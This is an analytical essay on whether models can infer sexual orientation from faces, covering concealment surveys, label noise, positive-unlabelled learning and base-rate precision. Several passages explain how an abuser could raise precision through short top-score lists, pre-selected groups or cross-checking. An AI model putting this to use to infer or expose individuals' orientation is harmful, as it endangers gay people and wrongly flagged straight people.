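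The stricter rule therefore made the labels more reliable, but it also made the sample less typical. Gelman and colleagues object that men who publicly like such pages may also use their facial expressions to show that they are gay. If so, the men in the Facebook test were unusually easy to recognise as gay.

Researchers can also avoid the two-way split. Bjornsdottir and colleagues asked the 170 people in their photographs to rate their attraction to women and to men separately, each from 1 to 7. They subtracted the rating for a person's own gender from the rating for the other, which gave a score from −6, for exclusive attraction to one's own gender, to 6, for exclusive attraction to the other. Strangers' guesses from the photographs correlated at about 0.34 with this score. The score handles partial attraction better than a "looking for" field does, but somebody strongly attracted to both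 men and women scores 0, and so does somebody attracted to neither.

### How many people conceal their orientation?

Some people disclose their sexual orientation in a survey but have told nobody else. In Mexico's national survey, 13% of the people who said they were not heterosexual had never shared this with anyone, or about 0.7% of all adults. Ghaziani (2017), in *The Closet*, quotes an estimate that 0.3% of adults identify as lesbian, gay or bisexual but have never told anyone. Both figures are minimums because they leave out people who also concealed their orientation from the survey.

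To reach those people, researchers use a veiled question, also called a list experiment. They randomly split their sample in half. One half sees four harmless statements and reports how many are true, without saying which. The other half sees the same four and a sensitive fifth, such as "I am not heterosexual". If the first half averages 2.10 true statements and the second half 2.25, about 15% of the second half must have counted the fifth statement. Nobody can tell whether a particular person counted it, unless that person reports that all five are true.

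The best-known experiment of this kind appears in *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment* (Coffman, Coffman and Ericson, 2017). It used a large online sample of Americans that was diverse but not representative. The veil raised reports of a non-heterosexual identity by 65% and of same-sex sexual experience by 59%. If the veiled answers were truthful, about two in five non-heterosexual people in the sample would have denied that identity when asked directly, even online.

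A newer American experiment suggests more concealment. In *Covariate-dependent Reporting Bias*, Deal (2025) surveyed 2,501 people on Prolific. Asked directly, 16% said they were not heterosexual, compared with an estimated 31% when people reported only how many statements on a list were true of them. This method needs large samples. If people's counts typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error on the 31% is around 8 percentage points.

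*How Accurately are Household Surveys Measuring the Size and Inequalities...* (Ham, Guarin and Ruiz, 2023) compared estimates of the LGBT share of Bogotá's population, which were 1–4% in household surveys and 12–22% with veiled questions. According to a summary from the Universidad de los Andes, the figure for same-sex attraction rose from 4.1% to 22.1% with veiled questions, and the figure for gender identity, the item that covers transgender people, rose from 1.0% to 11.6%.

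An online experiment in Mexico found the opposite. Gutiérrez and Rubli ran it with 10,003 employed people, separately from the national survey they also describe. Veiled questions produced slightly lower figures than direct ones for attraction, behaviour and identity, though the differences within age groups were not statistically significant. The researchers do not treat either set of answers as closer to the truth.

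Careless answers could explain part of the disagreement. Someone who picks a number at random will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five. If one person in ten did this, a true share of 5% would be measured as 9.5%. The Bogotá figure for gender identity looks like an example, since just under 1% of the people in Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' survey were transgender. If a little over a fifth of the Bogotá respondents guessed, their guesses would explain the entire rise from 1.0% to 11.6%. The same amount of guessing would not explain all of the rise in same-sex attraction, because the true share would still have to be about 14%, more than three times what people said directly.

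Coffman and colleagues guarded against this by also veiling eight harmless statements, on topics such as whether the person was wearing a wristwatch. The veil made no significant difference for seven of them. This is good evidence that the method did not simply inflate every estimate, although guessing pulls estimates towards 50%, so it would not show up in a statement that is true of about half the sample. Deal also checked for guessing and found no sign of it.

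Some people conceal their orientation from surveys. The estimated share of non-heterosexual people who do so ranges from almost none to about half in the US and Mexican experiments, and is higher still in Bogotá. Veiled questions protect people by making it impossible to know what any individual answered, so they can't supply better labels for training a model.

They can, however, show what people who conceal are like on average. Deal did this with Coffman and colleagues' data. Of the people who directly reported a same-sex experience, 23% were Christian, compared with 36% of the whole sample. Among everyone who reported such an experience under the veil, the estimate was 34%. People willing to answer directly made up about 60% of that larger group, so about 49% of the remaining 40% must have been Christian to bring the average to 34%. Guessing spread evenly across the sample could have raised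 that share to 36% at most. Christians with same-sex experience were therefore probably less likely than non-Christians to admit it.

Deal's survey suggests that people who conceal a non-heterosexual identity are less distressed and better paid than those who disclose it. Differences in age, sex, race and religion explain part of this. The size of the income gap is hard to believe. In direct answers, non-heterosexual people earned $19,000 a year less than heterosexual people, but when Deal included those who disclosed their orientation only under the veil, they earned $30,000 more. This would require the people concealing their orientation to earn about $70,000 more than heterosexual people on average. They may in fact earn more, but the size of the gap is probably due to a noisy method.

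Comparisons between countries are even harder. Gutiérrez and Rubli cite national surveys in which 3.1% of people in the United Kingdom identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual and 4% of Canadian adults identified as LGBTQ+, both below the Mexican figures. Yet 41% of heterosexual Mexicans in the national survey opposed same-sex marriage. Mexico may have more non-heterosexual people, or the tablet and headphones may have made respondents there more willing to answer honestly, and we can't tell which from the surveys. Comparisons between age groups have the same problem. In direct answers, older Mexicans were much less likely than younger ones to identify as non-heterosexual, but in veiled answers this difference almost disappeared, which might mean that older people conceal more. People have the strongest reasons to hide their orientation where same-sex behaviour is a crime, and none of these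 surveys took place in such a country.

### What would make a model's answer correct?

Suppose a man is attracted almost entirely to men but has never told anyone, calls himself straight, and is looking for a wife on a dating site. If a model flags him as gay, a test like Wang and Kosinski's would record a mistake, because his profile says he is looking for women. Whether the model is actually wrong depends on his actual orientation, and people who have thought about the subject disagree about how to determine that.

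When a model and a profile disagree about someone's orientation, many would say that the model is right. They see orientation as a stable trait that labels measure with some error. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues criticize the face study but agree that orientation is much more than a choice. They quote a 2001 report in which the US Surgeon General, David Satcher, wrote that orientation is usually settled by adolescence and that no valid scientific evidence shows it can be changed. Kosinski and Wang's reply about wrong labels also makes sense only if people have an actual orientation that a label can fail to match.

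This view explains how a person can hide their orientation or discover it late. But it doesn't set a threshold for how much attraction to men makes a man gay, and survey totals differ greatly depending on the threshold used. It also makes the published accuracy figures provisional, because when the model and the label disagree, either could be wrong. That uncertainty is dangerous if an official believes the model detects a hidden trait, because he can then dismiss a man's denial as a faulty label.

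Gelman and colleagues reject the assumption behind such readings that there is an essential homosexual nature for a machine to detect. They describe a "fallacy of decontextualized measurement", in which researchers treat something social as if it could be tested for like streptococcus, with a clear positive or negative result. In their account, the researchers who made this mistake reduced a sliding scale to yes or no and tested on groups that were half gay, which almost no real population is. The most serious problem, they argue, was that the researchers removed the social setting that gives the signals their meaning.

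Gelman and colleagues argue that "gaydar" began as a way for gay people to recognise one another while staying inconspicuous to everyone else. They distinguish active gaydar, in which members of the group send each other coded messages, from passive gaydar, in which outsiders pick up some of those messages. They suspect that many or most of the distinctive features are choices. The dating-site users had chosen to be visible, since they identified as gay and wanted others on the site to know. Signals also change with time and place. Gelman and colleagues contrast the guarded style of the American figure skater Johnny Weir with the openness of Adam Rippon ten years later. They also note that some straight people, such as "metrosexual" men, look gay to others.

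On this view, the model's answer about the 35-year-old man is neither right nor wrong until someone specifies a setting. The answer shows that his picture resembles those of men who sought men on one American website. Gelman and colleagues suggest ways to report such results more honestly, including a third category for uncertain classifications. They also propose running the same method on other pairs of groups, such as users of two different straight dating sites. If a classifier could separate those groups just as well, its success with gay and straight users would be much less remarkable.

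Gelman and colleagues make a stronger case about signals than about attraction. Grooming, expression and the word "gay" clearly depend on time and place, but it doesn't follow that desire does. The 35-year-old man would presumably still be attracted to men in a country with no dating sites and no such word. Gelman and colleagues do not deny this outright. They accept that face shape may be weakly correlated with orientation, and they reject the conclusions people drew from the face study's classification results, but not the results themselves.

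A third group holds that the man is straight if he says he is, whatever a model infers from his photograph. The basis for this view is that sexual identity is "by definition self-reported", as Deal writes in his slides. That seems right for identity, at least, because nobody can find out that a person identifies as gay except through something the person says or would say. A model can then be correct only by predicting how the person would describe themselves, and if they have not settled on a description, there is no correct answer yet.

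But people describe their orientation differently to different listeners. The share of Deal's respondents who were non-heterosexual was about twice as high under the veil as in direct answers, and it would be odd to treat the less private answer as final. The view works better if the label that counts is the one a person would give with nothing to fear. Then a gay man who tells the police he is straight does not change his orientation by saying so. The man of 35 still calls himself straight even in private, so on this view the model is wrong about him, however strongly he is attracted to men.

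## Can a model trained on people who are out find people who are not?

Wang and Kosinski write that correcting the labels of gay people wrongly recorded as straight would probably raise their face classifier's accuracy. They also write that if people with "more discernibly gay faces" come out more often, the classifier would do worse on people who are not out. These claims are hard to combine, because a gay man whom the dating site recorded as straight is probably not out, at least there. Correcting his label could raise or lower the classifier's score depending on what he looks like, and Wang and Kosinski had no data on that.

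### When correcting the labels raises accuracy

Suppose that label errors have nothing to do with appearance. Gay men recorded as straight then get the same range of scores as gay men recorded as gay. Let *a* be the share of people labelled gay who are actually straight, and *b* the share of people labelled straight who are actually gay. The observed AUC is the one a researcher calculates from the labels, and the true AUC is the one they would calculate if they knew everyone's underlying orientation. The two are related by a simple formula:

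observed AUC − 0.5 = (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUC − 0.5)

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, prove an equivalent result. It can be derived by comparing random pairs of people, one labelled gay and one labelled straight. In a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of the pairs, both labels are right, and the person labelled gay scores higher with probability equal to the true AUC. In a share *ab*, both labels are wrong, so ranking the pair correctly counts as an error. In the remaining pairs, both people have the same orientation, and the one labelled gay scores higher half the time. The measured AUC's margin over 0.5 is therefore the true margin multiplied by (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) − *ab* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

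The face classifier's observed AUC for men was 0.81 with one photograph. If everyone labelled gay was gay (*a* = 0) and 5% of the men labelled straight were gay too (*b* = 0.05), the true AUC would be 0.5 + 0.31/0.95, or about 0.83. With 10% of the straight group mislabelled, it would be 0.84. Errors of this kind would have to be very common to change the AUC much.

Jain and colleagues also show that, as long as the labels are more informative than chance and the observed AUC is above 0.5, errors like these always make the observed AUC lower than the true one. Wang and Kosinski's first statement is therefore correct under this assumption. But the assumption is strong, because people do not decide at random whether to come out. When Jain and colleagues tested their correction on twelve public datasets, they chose at random which positive examples to label, so the errors were unrelated to the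 model's inputs.

### When correcting them lowers accuracy

Selective disclosure occurs when people who declare an orientation differ, in ways a model can detect, from people who share that orientation but do not declare it. This can affect the AUC, as an invented example shows.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 gay men, half show some visible cue, such as a hairstyle, an expression or the shape of the jaw. Of the men with the cue, 80% are out, compared with 20% of those without it. Among straight men, 20% show the cue. The model simply gives a higher score to anyone who has it.

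There are 500 gay men who are out, and 400 of them (80%) show the cue. There are also 500 who are not out, and 100 of them (20%) show it, the same share as among straight men. With a yes-or-no cue, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of gay men who show the cue and the share of straight men who do. It is therefore 0.80 for gay men who are out, 0.50 for those who are not, and 0.65 for all gay men.

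Suppose the 500 men who are not out are on a dating site, looking for women, and are therefore among 10,000 men labelled straight. A researcher who trusts the labels will measure an AUC of 0.80, because the mislabelled men look just like the straight men around them. Since 5% of the group is mislabelled, the formula for random errors predicts a true AUC of about 0.82. If the researcher corrects the labels, however, the AUC falls to 0.65, because 400 gay men whom the model missed are no longer counted as straight.

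How far the AUC falls depends on how strongly the cue is correlated with being out. In each row of the next table, half of gay men show the cue and half are out.

| Out, among gay men with the cue | Out, among gay men without it | AUC, men who are out | AUC, men who are not out | AUC, all gay men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
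| 90% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

In the last row, the model does worse than guessing on men who are not out, because they show the cue less often than straight men do. That could happen if men hiding their orientation took more care than straight men to avoid looking gay.

A test on men who are out measures only the third column, so it does not show how the model would do on anyone else. An AUC of 0.80 could come from the third row, or from a cue that 80% of gay men show whether or not they are out. Howard made a similar point about the face study in 2017. He thought that the classifier would quite likely work on populations similar to the dating site's users, but that the study gave no way to know how similar they must be.

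### What a model learns from declared labels

Computer scientists meet the same problem in other data and call it positive-unlabelled learning. Some positive examples have labels, and everything else could be positive or negative. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a review by Bekker and Davis (2018), gives the examples of medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have, and surveys in which smokers deny smoking. Declared orientation fits this pattern if few straight people declare that they are gay. The gay labels are then reliable, while the rest of the data mixes straight people with gay people who have not declared their orientation.

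A model trained on such data estimates how likely someone with features *x* is to declare that they are gay. This is a product of two probabilities:

P(declares gay given *x*) = P(gay given *x*) × P(declares given gay and *x*)

The person using the model wants only the first factor on the right, the chance that someone with those features is gay. The second factor, known in the field as the propensity score, is the chance that a gay person with those features will say so. The model's output can be low because few people with those features are gay, or because gay people with those features rarely say they are.

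Suppose that four in every 100 men with one look declare that they are gay, and two in every 100 men with another look do. The model ranks men with the first look as more likely to be gay. But if every gay man with the first look declares and only one in five with the second does, then 4% of the first group and 10% of the second are gay, and the ranking is the wrong way round. The declared labels would be the same if every gay man in both groups declared, in which case the ranking would be right. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that nobody can separate the share of men who are gay from the share of gay men who declare it without a further assumption.

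Researchers usually assume that labelled examples are "selected completely at random", meaning that every gay person is equally likely to declare their orientation, whatever their features. The propensity score is then a constant. It scales all of the model's scores by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change, and a researcher who knows the constant can divide the scores by it to recover P(gay given *x*).

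Bekker and colleagues proposed a weaker assumption, called "selected at random". Despite its name, it allows people with different features to declare at different rates. It requires only that the rate depend on nothing besides the features in the data. For example, gay men with beards could be less likely to declare than gay men without them, but two gay men with identical features would have to be equally likely to declare.

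Photographs probably fail even this test. Whether a man comes out may depend on how his family would react, which his picture does not show, or on his religion, which it usually does not show. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, a 2024 paper on how to check these assumptions, concludes that modelling becomes impossible when labelling depends on variables missing from the data. That is too strict for the question here, because the product above still holds if the second factor is the average rate of declaring among gay people who look alike, whatever their reasons. But someone still has to find out what that average is.

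If researchers knew how likely gay people with given features were to declare their orientation, they could correct for the difference by weighting. When people with certain features have a one-in-five chance of declaring, each one who declares counts as five. In the invented example, each of the 400 men who are out and have the cue would count as 1.25 men, and each of the 100 who are out and lack it would count as five. That gives 500 of each, which matches the true numbers among the gay men, and the AUC comes out at the correct value of 0.65. *PUe* (2026) combines such weights with newer training methods, because labelled examples in practice are often a biased sample.

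When the propensity scores are unknown, Bekker and colleagues estimate them together with the classifier. To do this, they assume that labelling depends on fewer features than the characteristic itself does. The assumption is reasonable if, for example, some measurements became available only after a doctor had made the diagnosis. It is hard to defend for faces, because any feature that hints at a man's orientation is also visible to other people and may affect whether he is out.

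Veiled survey questions, which hide each person's answer, might help test whether a classifier can find people who are not out. Researchers have used them to estimate how concealment varies with age or religion, but not with appearance. They could ask a veiled question of volunteers who also supply a photograph, then compare the results for people with high and low classifier scores. With a very large sample, they could estimate roughly how many gay people the classifier ranks low without learning who they are.

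Some kinds of selective disclosure leave the ranking intact. Bekker and Davis describe one in which positive examples that look more like negatives are less likely to be labeled. Both factors in the product then rise together, so people with a higher chance of being gay still get higher scores. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a related result for a class of label errors that are most common in borderline cases, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

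This is less reassuring than it sounds, both for anyone relying on the published accuracy and for a would-be spy. The invented cue meets Bekker and Davis's condition. It is more common among gay men than straight men, so ranking men with the cue higher is right for the population as a whole. But the model still does no better than chance on gay men who are not out. Even the best ranking available from the features can therefore be useless for finding the people its operator most wants to find.

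### Evidence from people who conceal

No published study appears to have tested a face classifier on people known not to be out. Such people would have to identify themselves to the researchers. A small study of Facebook friendships came closer. It included a few gay men whose profiles did not state their orientation, but it didn't use faces.

Kosinski and Wang call their reliance on openly gay dating-site users "a serious limitation", but argue that the pictures were not especially revealing. As evidence, they cite the Facebook test and the fact that human judges did no better with these pictures than judges in earlier studies had done with standardised laboratory photographs. This helps answer the worry about flattering dating pictures, but it doesn't show that the model would work on people who are not out. The gay people in the laboratory photographs had presumably volunteered as gay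 people, and the men in the Facebook test were not hiding their orientation either.

The most direct evidence comes from human judges. Tskhay and Rule (2015), in *Internalized Homophobia Influences Perceptions of Men’s Sexual Orientation*, photographed 78 gay men in a laboratory under the same lighting and at the same distance, looking at the camera with a neutral expression. They cropped each picture to the head and digitally removed any piercings. The men reported how far they were out to their family, straight friends, LGBTQ friends and co-workers, from 1 (out to none) to 4 (out to all). 49 online raters, nearly all straight, judged how gay each man looked, from 1 (straight) to 7 (gay).

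Men who were less out looked less gay to the raters. The correlation was 0.26, so differences in how out the men were accounted for about 7% of the variation in their ratings. On the fitted trend, a man who was out to nobody would be rated 2.72 and a man who was out to everybody about 3.4.

Tskhay and Rule compared the 2.72 with an average of 3.88 for 44 straight men. Taken at face value, this would mean gay men who are out to nobody look straighter than straight men, as in the last row of the table above. But the straight men's photographs came from an earlier study, and a different group of people rated them. The gay men in the new photographs averaged 3.21 overall, and even those out to everybody would fall below 3.88. The two sets of photographs, or the two groups of raters, probably differed in some way unrelated to concealment.

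The trend among the gay men is more trustworthy, because the same people rated all of them under the same conditions. Ratings of men who are out to everybody and men who are out to nobody differ by about 0.66 points, nearly the standard deviation of the men's ratings, 0.70. If a classifier has an AUC of 0.81 for men who are out to everybody, and its scores drop by the same number of standard deviations for men who are out to nobody, a rough calculation puts its AUC for the second group at about 0.58, assuming the scores follow bell curves. However, the study's margin of error is so wide that the same calculation gives anything from 0.78 to far below 0.5, and a classifier may not respond to the same features as human raters.

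The study also had few men who mostly concealed their orientation. All the participants had answered a request for gay men, so they were out to some extent, and their average on the four-point scale was 3.15. Ten more men came to the laboratory but declined to be photographed. Tskhay and Rule expect the effect to be stronger among men who guard their orientation more closely. They did not study women, and they could not test the raters' accuracy because all the men in the new photographs were gay.

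### Does coming out change how people look?

Tskhay and Rule offer two explanations for their result. Men who conceal their orientation may groom themselves or use their faces differently to pass as straight. Alternatively, men whom others already assume are gay may be "forced" to come out, while men who look straight can put it off. Under either explanation, a classifier trained on men who are out would be less accurate on men who are not.

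If concealment alters a man's appearance, he should become easier to identify once he comes out, but if men who are easier to identify are simply more likely to come out, his face need not change. Kosinski and Wang argue that the face classifier relied largely on fixed features. Even if it did, that would protect its accuracy only against deliberate disguise, because a fixed feature can still influence who comes out.

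In a study of voices, 309 listeners heard recordings of 14 young male YouTubers, some gay and some straight. The gay men sounded more gay after they came out publicly than before, while the straight men, who were matched for age, sounded increasingly straight over time. In a separate experiment with simulated conversations, gay speakers sounded more gay when addressing someone they had found it easy to come out to than when addressing someone they had found it hard to tell or had not told. Voices may be easier to adjust than faces, but these results make it more plausible that people's appearance changes too.

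Trying to hide one's orientation does not always work, however. Sylva, Rieger and colleagues (2009), in *Concealment of Sexual Orientation*, filmed gay and straight volunteers talking about the weather and asked the gay ones to hide any behaviour that might give them away. Viewers found the gay volunteers harder to identify when they did this, but could still tell them apart from the straight ones. In a second experiment, a mock job interview, gay men were even less successful at hiding their orientation, possibly because the interview took more of their attention.

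This suggests that a model might detect signs of orientation even in people who are trying to conceal it. Kosinski and Wang make a similar point about photographs, writing that many grooming and fashion choices are unconscious and that removing the revealing ones might require a person to change how they live. But Sylva and colleagues' volunteers were trying to conceal their orientation for a few minutes because they had been told to, whereas a man who is not out may have had years of practice. The videos also captured speech and movement, which Tskhay and Rule suggest are harder to control than a face in a still photograph.

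The before-and-after method used for the YouTubers would also work for faces. Researchers could ask people who are now out for photographs from before they told anyone, collect photographs of straight people from the same years, and run an existing classifier on both. This would provide reliable labels for people who were not out at the time, without exposing anyone. The test would miss people who never come out, who may look different from those who do, but it would still be much closer to the situation people fear than a test on dating profiles.

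### People who are out only in some settings

Wang and Kosinski reply that people who are out in one setting may still need privacy in another, so a classifier that worked only on people who are out somewhere could still do harm. A man may look for men on a dating site but hide this from his employer, or be open at home and then travel to a country where sex between men is a crime.

The reply holds for people who are out to some people but not others, and there are probably many of them. Most of the non-heterosexual people in Mexico's national survey had told someone about their orientation, and many of them will have kept it from others. A classifier could out them to those others even if it doesn't work on people who are out to nobody.

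The answer depends on which picture the employer or official has. A man may look different on a staff badge or in a photograph for his parents than in his dating profile, just as the gay speakers sounded different depending on whom they were addressing. An official who has the dating profile doesn't need a classifier, because the profile already lists whom the man is looking for. The classifier adds information when the official has only a picture from a setting where the man is not out, but the dating-site test did not measure how well it works on such pictures.

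## How many of the people flagged would be flagged wrongly?

Even a model that worked equally well on everyone, out or not, could flag more straight people than gay people, because there are so many more straight people. The psychologist William Cox gives an example in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study challenges validity of 'gaydar'*. Suppose every gay man always wears a pink shirt, and so does one straight man in ten. About twice as many straight men as gay men would be wearing pink, so anyone who assumed that a man in a pink shirt was gay would be wrong two-thirds of the time.

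### Calculating precision

Precision, the share of flagged people who are gay, depends on the base rate *p*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*, which is the share of straight people whom the model flags. Out of *N* people, *Np* are gay and the model flags *Npr* of them. The other *N*(1 − *p*) are straight, and the model flags *N*(1 − *p*)*f* of those. Dividing the gay people flagged by everyone flagged, *N* cancels out:

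precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Gelman and colleagues work through a case in which 4% of people are gay and the model is right about 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people. So *r* is 0.9, *f* is 0.1, and precision is 0.036/(0.036 + 0.096), or 27%. In a million adults, the numbers would be:

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay | 40,000 | 36,000 | 4,000 |
| Straight | 960,000 | 96,000 | 864,000 |

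The model flags 132,000 people, more than three times as many as are gay, and it is wrong about 96,000 of them.

The same calculation is easier to follow with odds. Before flagging, the odds are one gay person for every 24 straight people. A flag multiplies those odds by *r*/*f*, which is 9 here, so among flagged people there are 9 gay people for every 24 straight people.

Even if the model found all 40,000 gay people, precision would rise only to 29%. Lowering the false-positive rate, *f*, would help more. Gelman and colleagues show that for more than half of the flagged people to be gay, *f* must be below *pr*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate and *r* is the share of gay people the model finds. With a base rate of 4%, a model that found every gay person could wrongly flag only about 4% of straight people. The 90% model would have a precision of 16% if 2% of people were gay and 50% if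 10% were, and both base rates are within the range that surveys give.

The 90% case also assumes a more accurate model than Wang and Kosinski's face classifier. If scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, being right about 90% of both groups requires an AUC of about 0.96. The classifier reached 0.91 for men with five photographs each. On the same assumption, it would have to flag about 27% of straight men to find 90% of gay men. If 4% of men were gay, only 12% of the men it flagged would be. With one photograph each, its AUC was 0.81, so finding 90% of gay men would mean flagging about half of all straight men, and 7% of the men flagged would be gay.

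People guessing from faces do worse still. Tabak and Zayas (2012), in *The Roles of Featural and Configural Face Processing in Snap Judgments*, showed students faces for a twentieth of a second each. The students judged 42% of the gay men to be gay, but also 36% of the straight men. For women the figures were 38% and 25%. If 4% of people were gay, then of those the students picked out, about 5% of the men and 6% of the women would be gay, hardly better than the 4% expected from choosing at random. Cox, Bischmann and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking the 'gaydar' myth*, make the same point about the 60% accuracy typical of such experiments, in which half of the faces belong to gay people. In a population that is 95% straight, a judge who was right about 60% of each group would pick out 38 straight people and three gay people out of every 100 people judged.

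### The simulation of 1,000 men

Wang and Kosinski's own illustration sounds much more alarming. They simulated 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, scored by the classifier with an AUC of 0.91, and counted the gay men among those with the highest scores. The last column below uses the formula to calculate the precision at the same thresholds if 4% of men were gay, as in Gelman and colleagues' case.

| Men selected | Gay | Straight | Precision | Recall | Precision if 4% were gay |
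|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 | 47% | 67% | 33% |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 | 77% | 33% | 65% |
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 13% | 83% |

If 70 men in a group of 1,000 are gay, a random draw of 100 would include about seven of them. Kosinski and Wang point out that even a perfect classifier would put 30 straight men in its top 100.

These results are compatible with the 27%, mainly because the thresholds differ. Gelman and colleagues chose a threshold at which the model flags nearly all gay people, but also one straight person in ten. At the top-10 threshold, the model flags one straight man in 930, but misses 61 of the 70 gay men. A flag at that threshold multiplies the odds that a man is gay by about 120, compared with 9 at the threshold Gelman and colleagues chose. The different base rates matter less, as the last column shows.

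Gelman and colleagues overreach in one sentence, when they write that the face study produced no results suggesting that most of the people flagged in the general population would be gay. This is true of a threshold that catches most gay people, but not of the 30 people with the highest scores, even at a 4% base rate, if the classifier works as well on the general population as it did on the dating site's users.

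That condition is doubtful, and the simulation also relies on an AUC that neither replication reached for men. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.91 gives about 44, 22 and 9 gay men in the three lists, close to the simulated numbers. The table below repeats the calculation for the AUCs that Dawei Wang found in his replication.

| | Gay men in top 100 | In top 30 | In top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
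| Wang and Kosinski's simulation (0.91) | 47 | 23 | 9 |
| Dawei Wang, five photographs (0.80) | 28 | 13 | 6 |
| Dawei Wang, one photograph (0.64) | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Random draw | 7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

With one photograph per man and the weaker classifier, most of the ten highest-scoring men would be straight. These estimates are rough, especially for the top 10, because real data is most likely to depart from a bell curve at the highest scores.

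### Why a short list is more useful to an abuser

A government that screened a million adults with the 90% model would have 132,000 people to investigate, nearly three-quarters of them straight. It might decide that this was too expensive, or that accusing so many people by mistake would cause trouble. Someone who wants only a few victims, such as a blackmailer, has neither problem. He can target the ten people with the highest scores, and it doesn't matter to him if he misses most of the gay men in the group.

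A long list can still be precise, because precision depends on the share of people selected rather than the number. In a million men like those in the simulation, the top 1% would be 10,000 men, about 9,000 of them gay. The operator would still have to obtain five suitable photographs of each of the million men and score them all.

An operator can also raise the base rate before running the model. If they started with a group in which 20% of people were gay, perhaps by choosing whose photographs to collect, the 90% model's precision would be 69%. Or they could check everyone the model flagged against a second source. If a second model were equally good and made unrelated mistakes, 32,400 of the gay people and 9,600 of the straight people on the first list would remain, and precision would rise from 27% to 77%. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, since a style that misleads one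 model may well mislead another.

None of this helps an employer who is curious about one employee, because there is no ranked list from which to pick the highest scores. If the 90% model flags the employee, the chance that he is gay rises from 4% to 27%. He is still probably straight, but a prejudiced employer may act on the flag anyway.

### A worst case for people who are not out

All of these figures assume that the model finds people who are not out as easily as people who are. If disclosure is selective, it may not. The following numbers are invented to show how bad the result could be, and are not an estimate. In the same million adults, half of the 40,000 gay people are out. The model flags 90% of those who are out but only 10% of those who are not, which is the same rate as for straight people.

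| | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gay and out | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Gay and not out | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Straight | 960,000 | 96,000 |

Among people who are not already out, the model flags 98,000, of whom 2,000, or 2%, are gay. Picking names at random from this group would be just as accurate, since 20,000 of the 980,000 people in it are gay. A higher threshold would not help if gay people who are not out get the same range of scores as straight people. The shorter list would mostly contain people who are already out.

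An operator who checked the model only against people known to be gay would not notice, because it found 18,000 of those 20,000.

If the model found half of the gay people who are not out, 9% of the flagged people who were not already out would be gay. If it found 90% of them, the figure would be 16%. That is still well below 27%, because half of the gay people are already out, so only about 2% of everyone else is gay.

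### Who is harmed by the mistakes

In most of these examples, straight people are the largest group at risk from the model, because a wrong guess can do harm if someone believes it. When the face study appeared, Ashland Johnson of the Human Rights Campaign, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, warned in a statement printed by The Advocate that a brutal regime might use such research against "people they believed to be gay". Johnson said this threatened LGBTQ and non-LGBTQ people alike.

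People already mistake straight people for gay without using a model. EDGE Media Network's *Straights Get Gay-Bashed, Too* describes how three men assaulted two straight brothers, Jose and Romel Sucuzhanay, in Brooklyn in December 2008. The brothers were walking home late at night, huddled together partly to keep warm.

Some straight people are probably more likely to be flagged wrongly than others. *Perceived Sexual Orientation Based on Vocal and Facial Stimuli*, a study of Czech men, cites research in which human raters mistook feminine straight people for gay and gender-typical gay people for straight. In the Czech study, women rated the gay men's faces as more heterosexual than the straight men's, possibly because they were looking for femininity and the gay men in the sample looked slightly more masculine. A face classifier could make similar mistakes, since the men whom Wang and Kosinski's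 model scored highest had more feminine faces on average. Straight men who look feminine and straight women who look masculine would then be most at risk of being flagged wrongly.

People can lose opportunities because they seem gay. In *Gay- and Lesbian-Sounding Auditory Cues Elicit Stereotyping and Discrimination*, Fasoli, Maass and colleagues (2017) played straight Italian listeners recordings of people saying a single neutral sentence, without mentioning anyone's orientation. Listeners considered the gay and lesbian speakers less suitable for a leadership position. In one of the experiments, 69% chose the straight man over the gay man as a discussion partner, though only the male listeners showed a clear preference. The researchers had picked a few speakers whose voices matched their orientation, so the study didn't directly test how listeners treat straight people with gay-sounding voices,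 but listeners had only the voices to judge by. Fasoli and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which listeners were explicitly told a man's orientation. His voice made a difference only when it clashed with that information, as when a straight man sounded gay.

### How much people trust a weak signal

An inaccurate model does less damage if its users know how often it is wrong, but research on first impressions suggests that many would not take this into account. *Fooled by First Impressions* (Olivola and Todorov, 2010) analysed more than a million guesses people made about strangers from photographs on a popular website. The guesses were generally less accurate than they would have been if people had ignored the photographs and relied on what they knew about how common each characteristic was. According to a review by Todorov, Olivola and colleagues (2015), the gap was largest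 for characteristics with very uneven base rates, such as sexual orientation and drug use.

In a second experiment, more than a thousand people guessed from photographs whether American politicians were Republicans or Democrats. Olivola and Todorov varied the share of Republicans from 10% to 90% and told half of the participants what it was. Anyone who knew that 90% were Republicans could have scored 90% by answering "Republican" every time, but participants did far worse. They beat the base rate only when the two parties were equally common. Confidence doesn't help to identify the good guesses either. Todorov and colleagues describe other studies of faces in which how well people thought they had done was almost unrelated to how well they had actually done.

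Those people judged faces themselves, without seeing a model's output. A score might make them more careful because it can express the uncertainty as a number, but the number can also mislead. Wang and Kosinski trained their classifier on a sample that was about half gay. In such a sample, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means that nine in ten people with that score are gay. In a population where 4% of people are gay, only 27% of people with that score would be gay. Gelman and colleagues note that a developer can adjust for the base rate, but an official who receives an unadjusted score of 0.9 has no reason to suspect that the person is probably straight.

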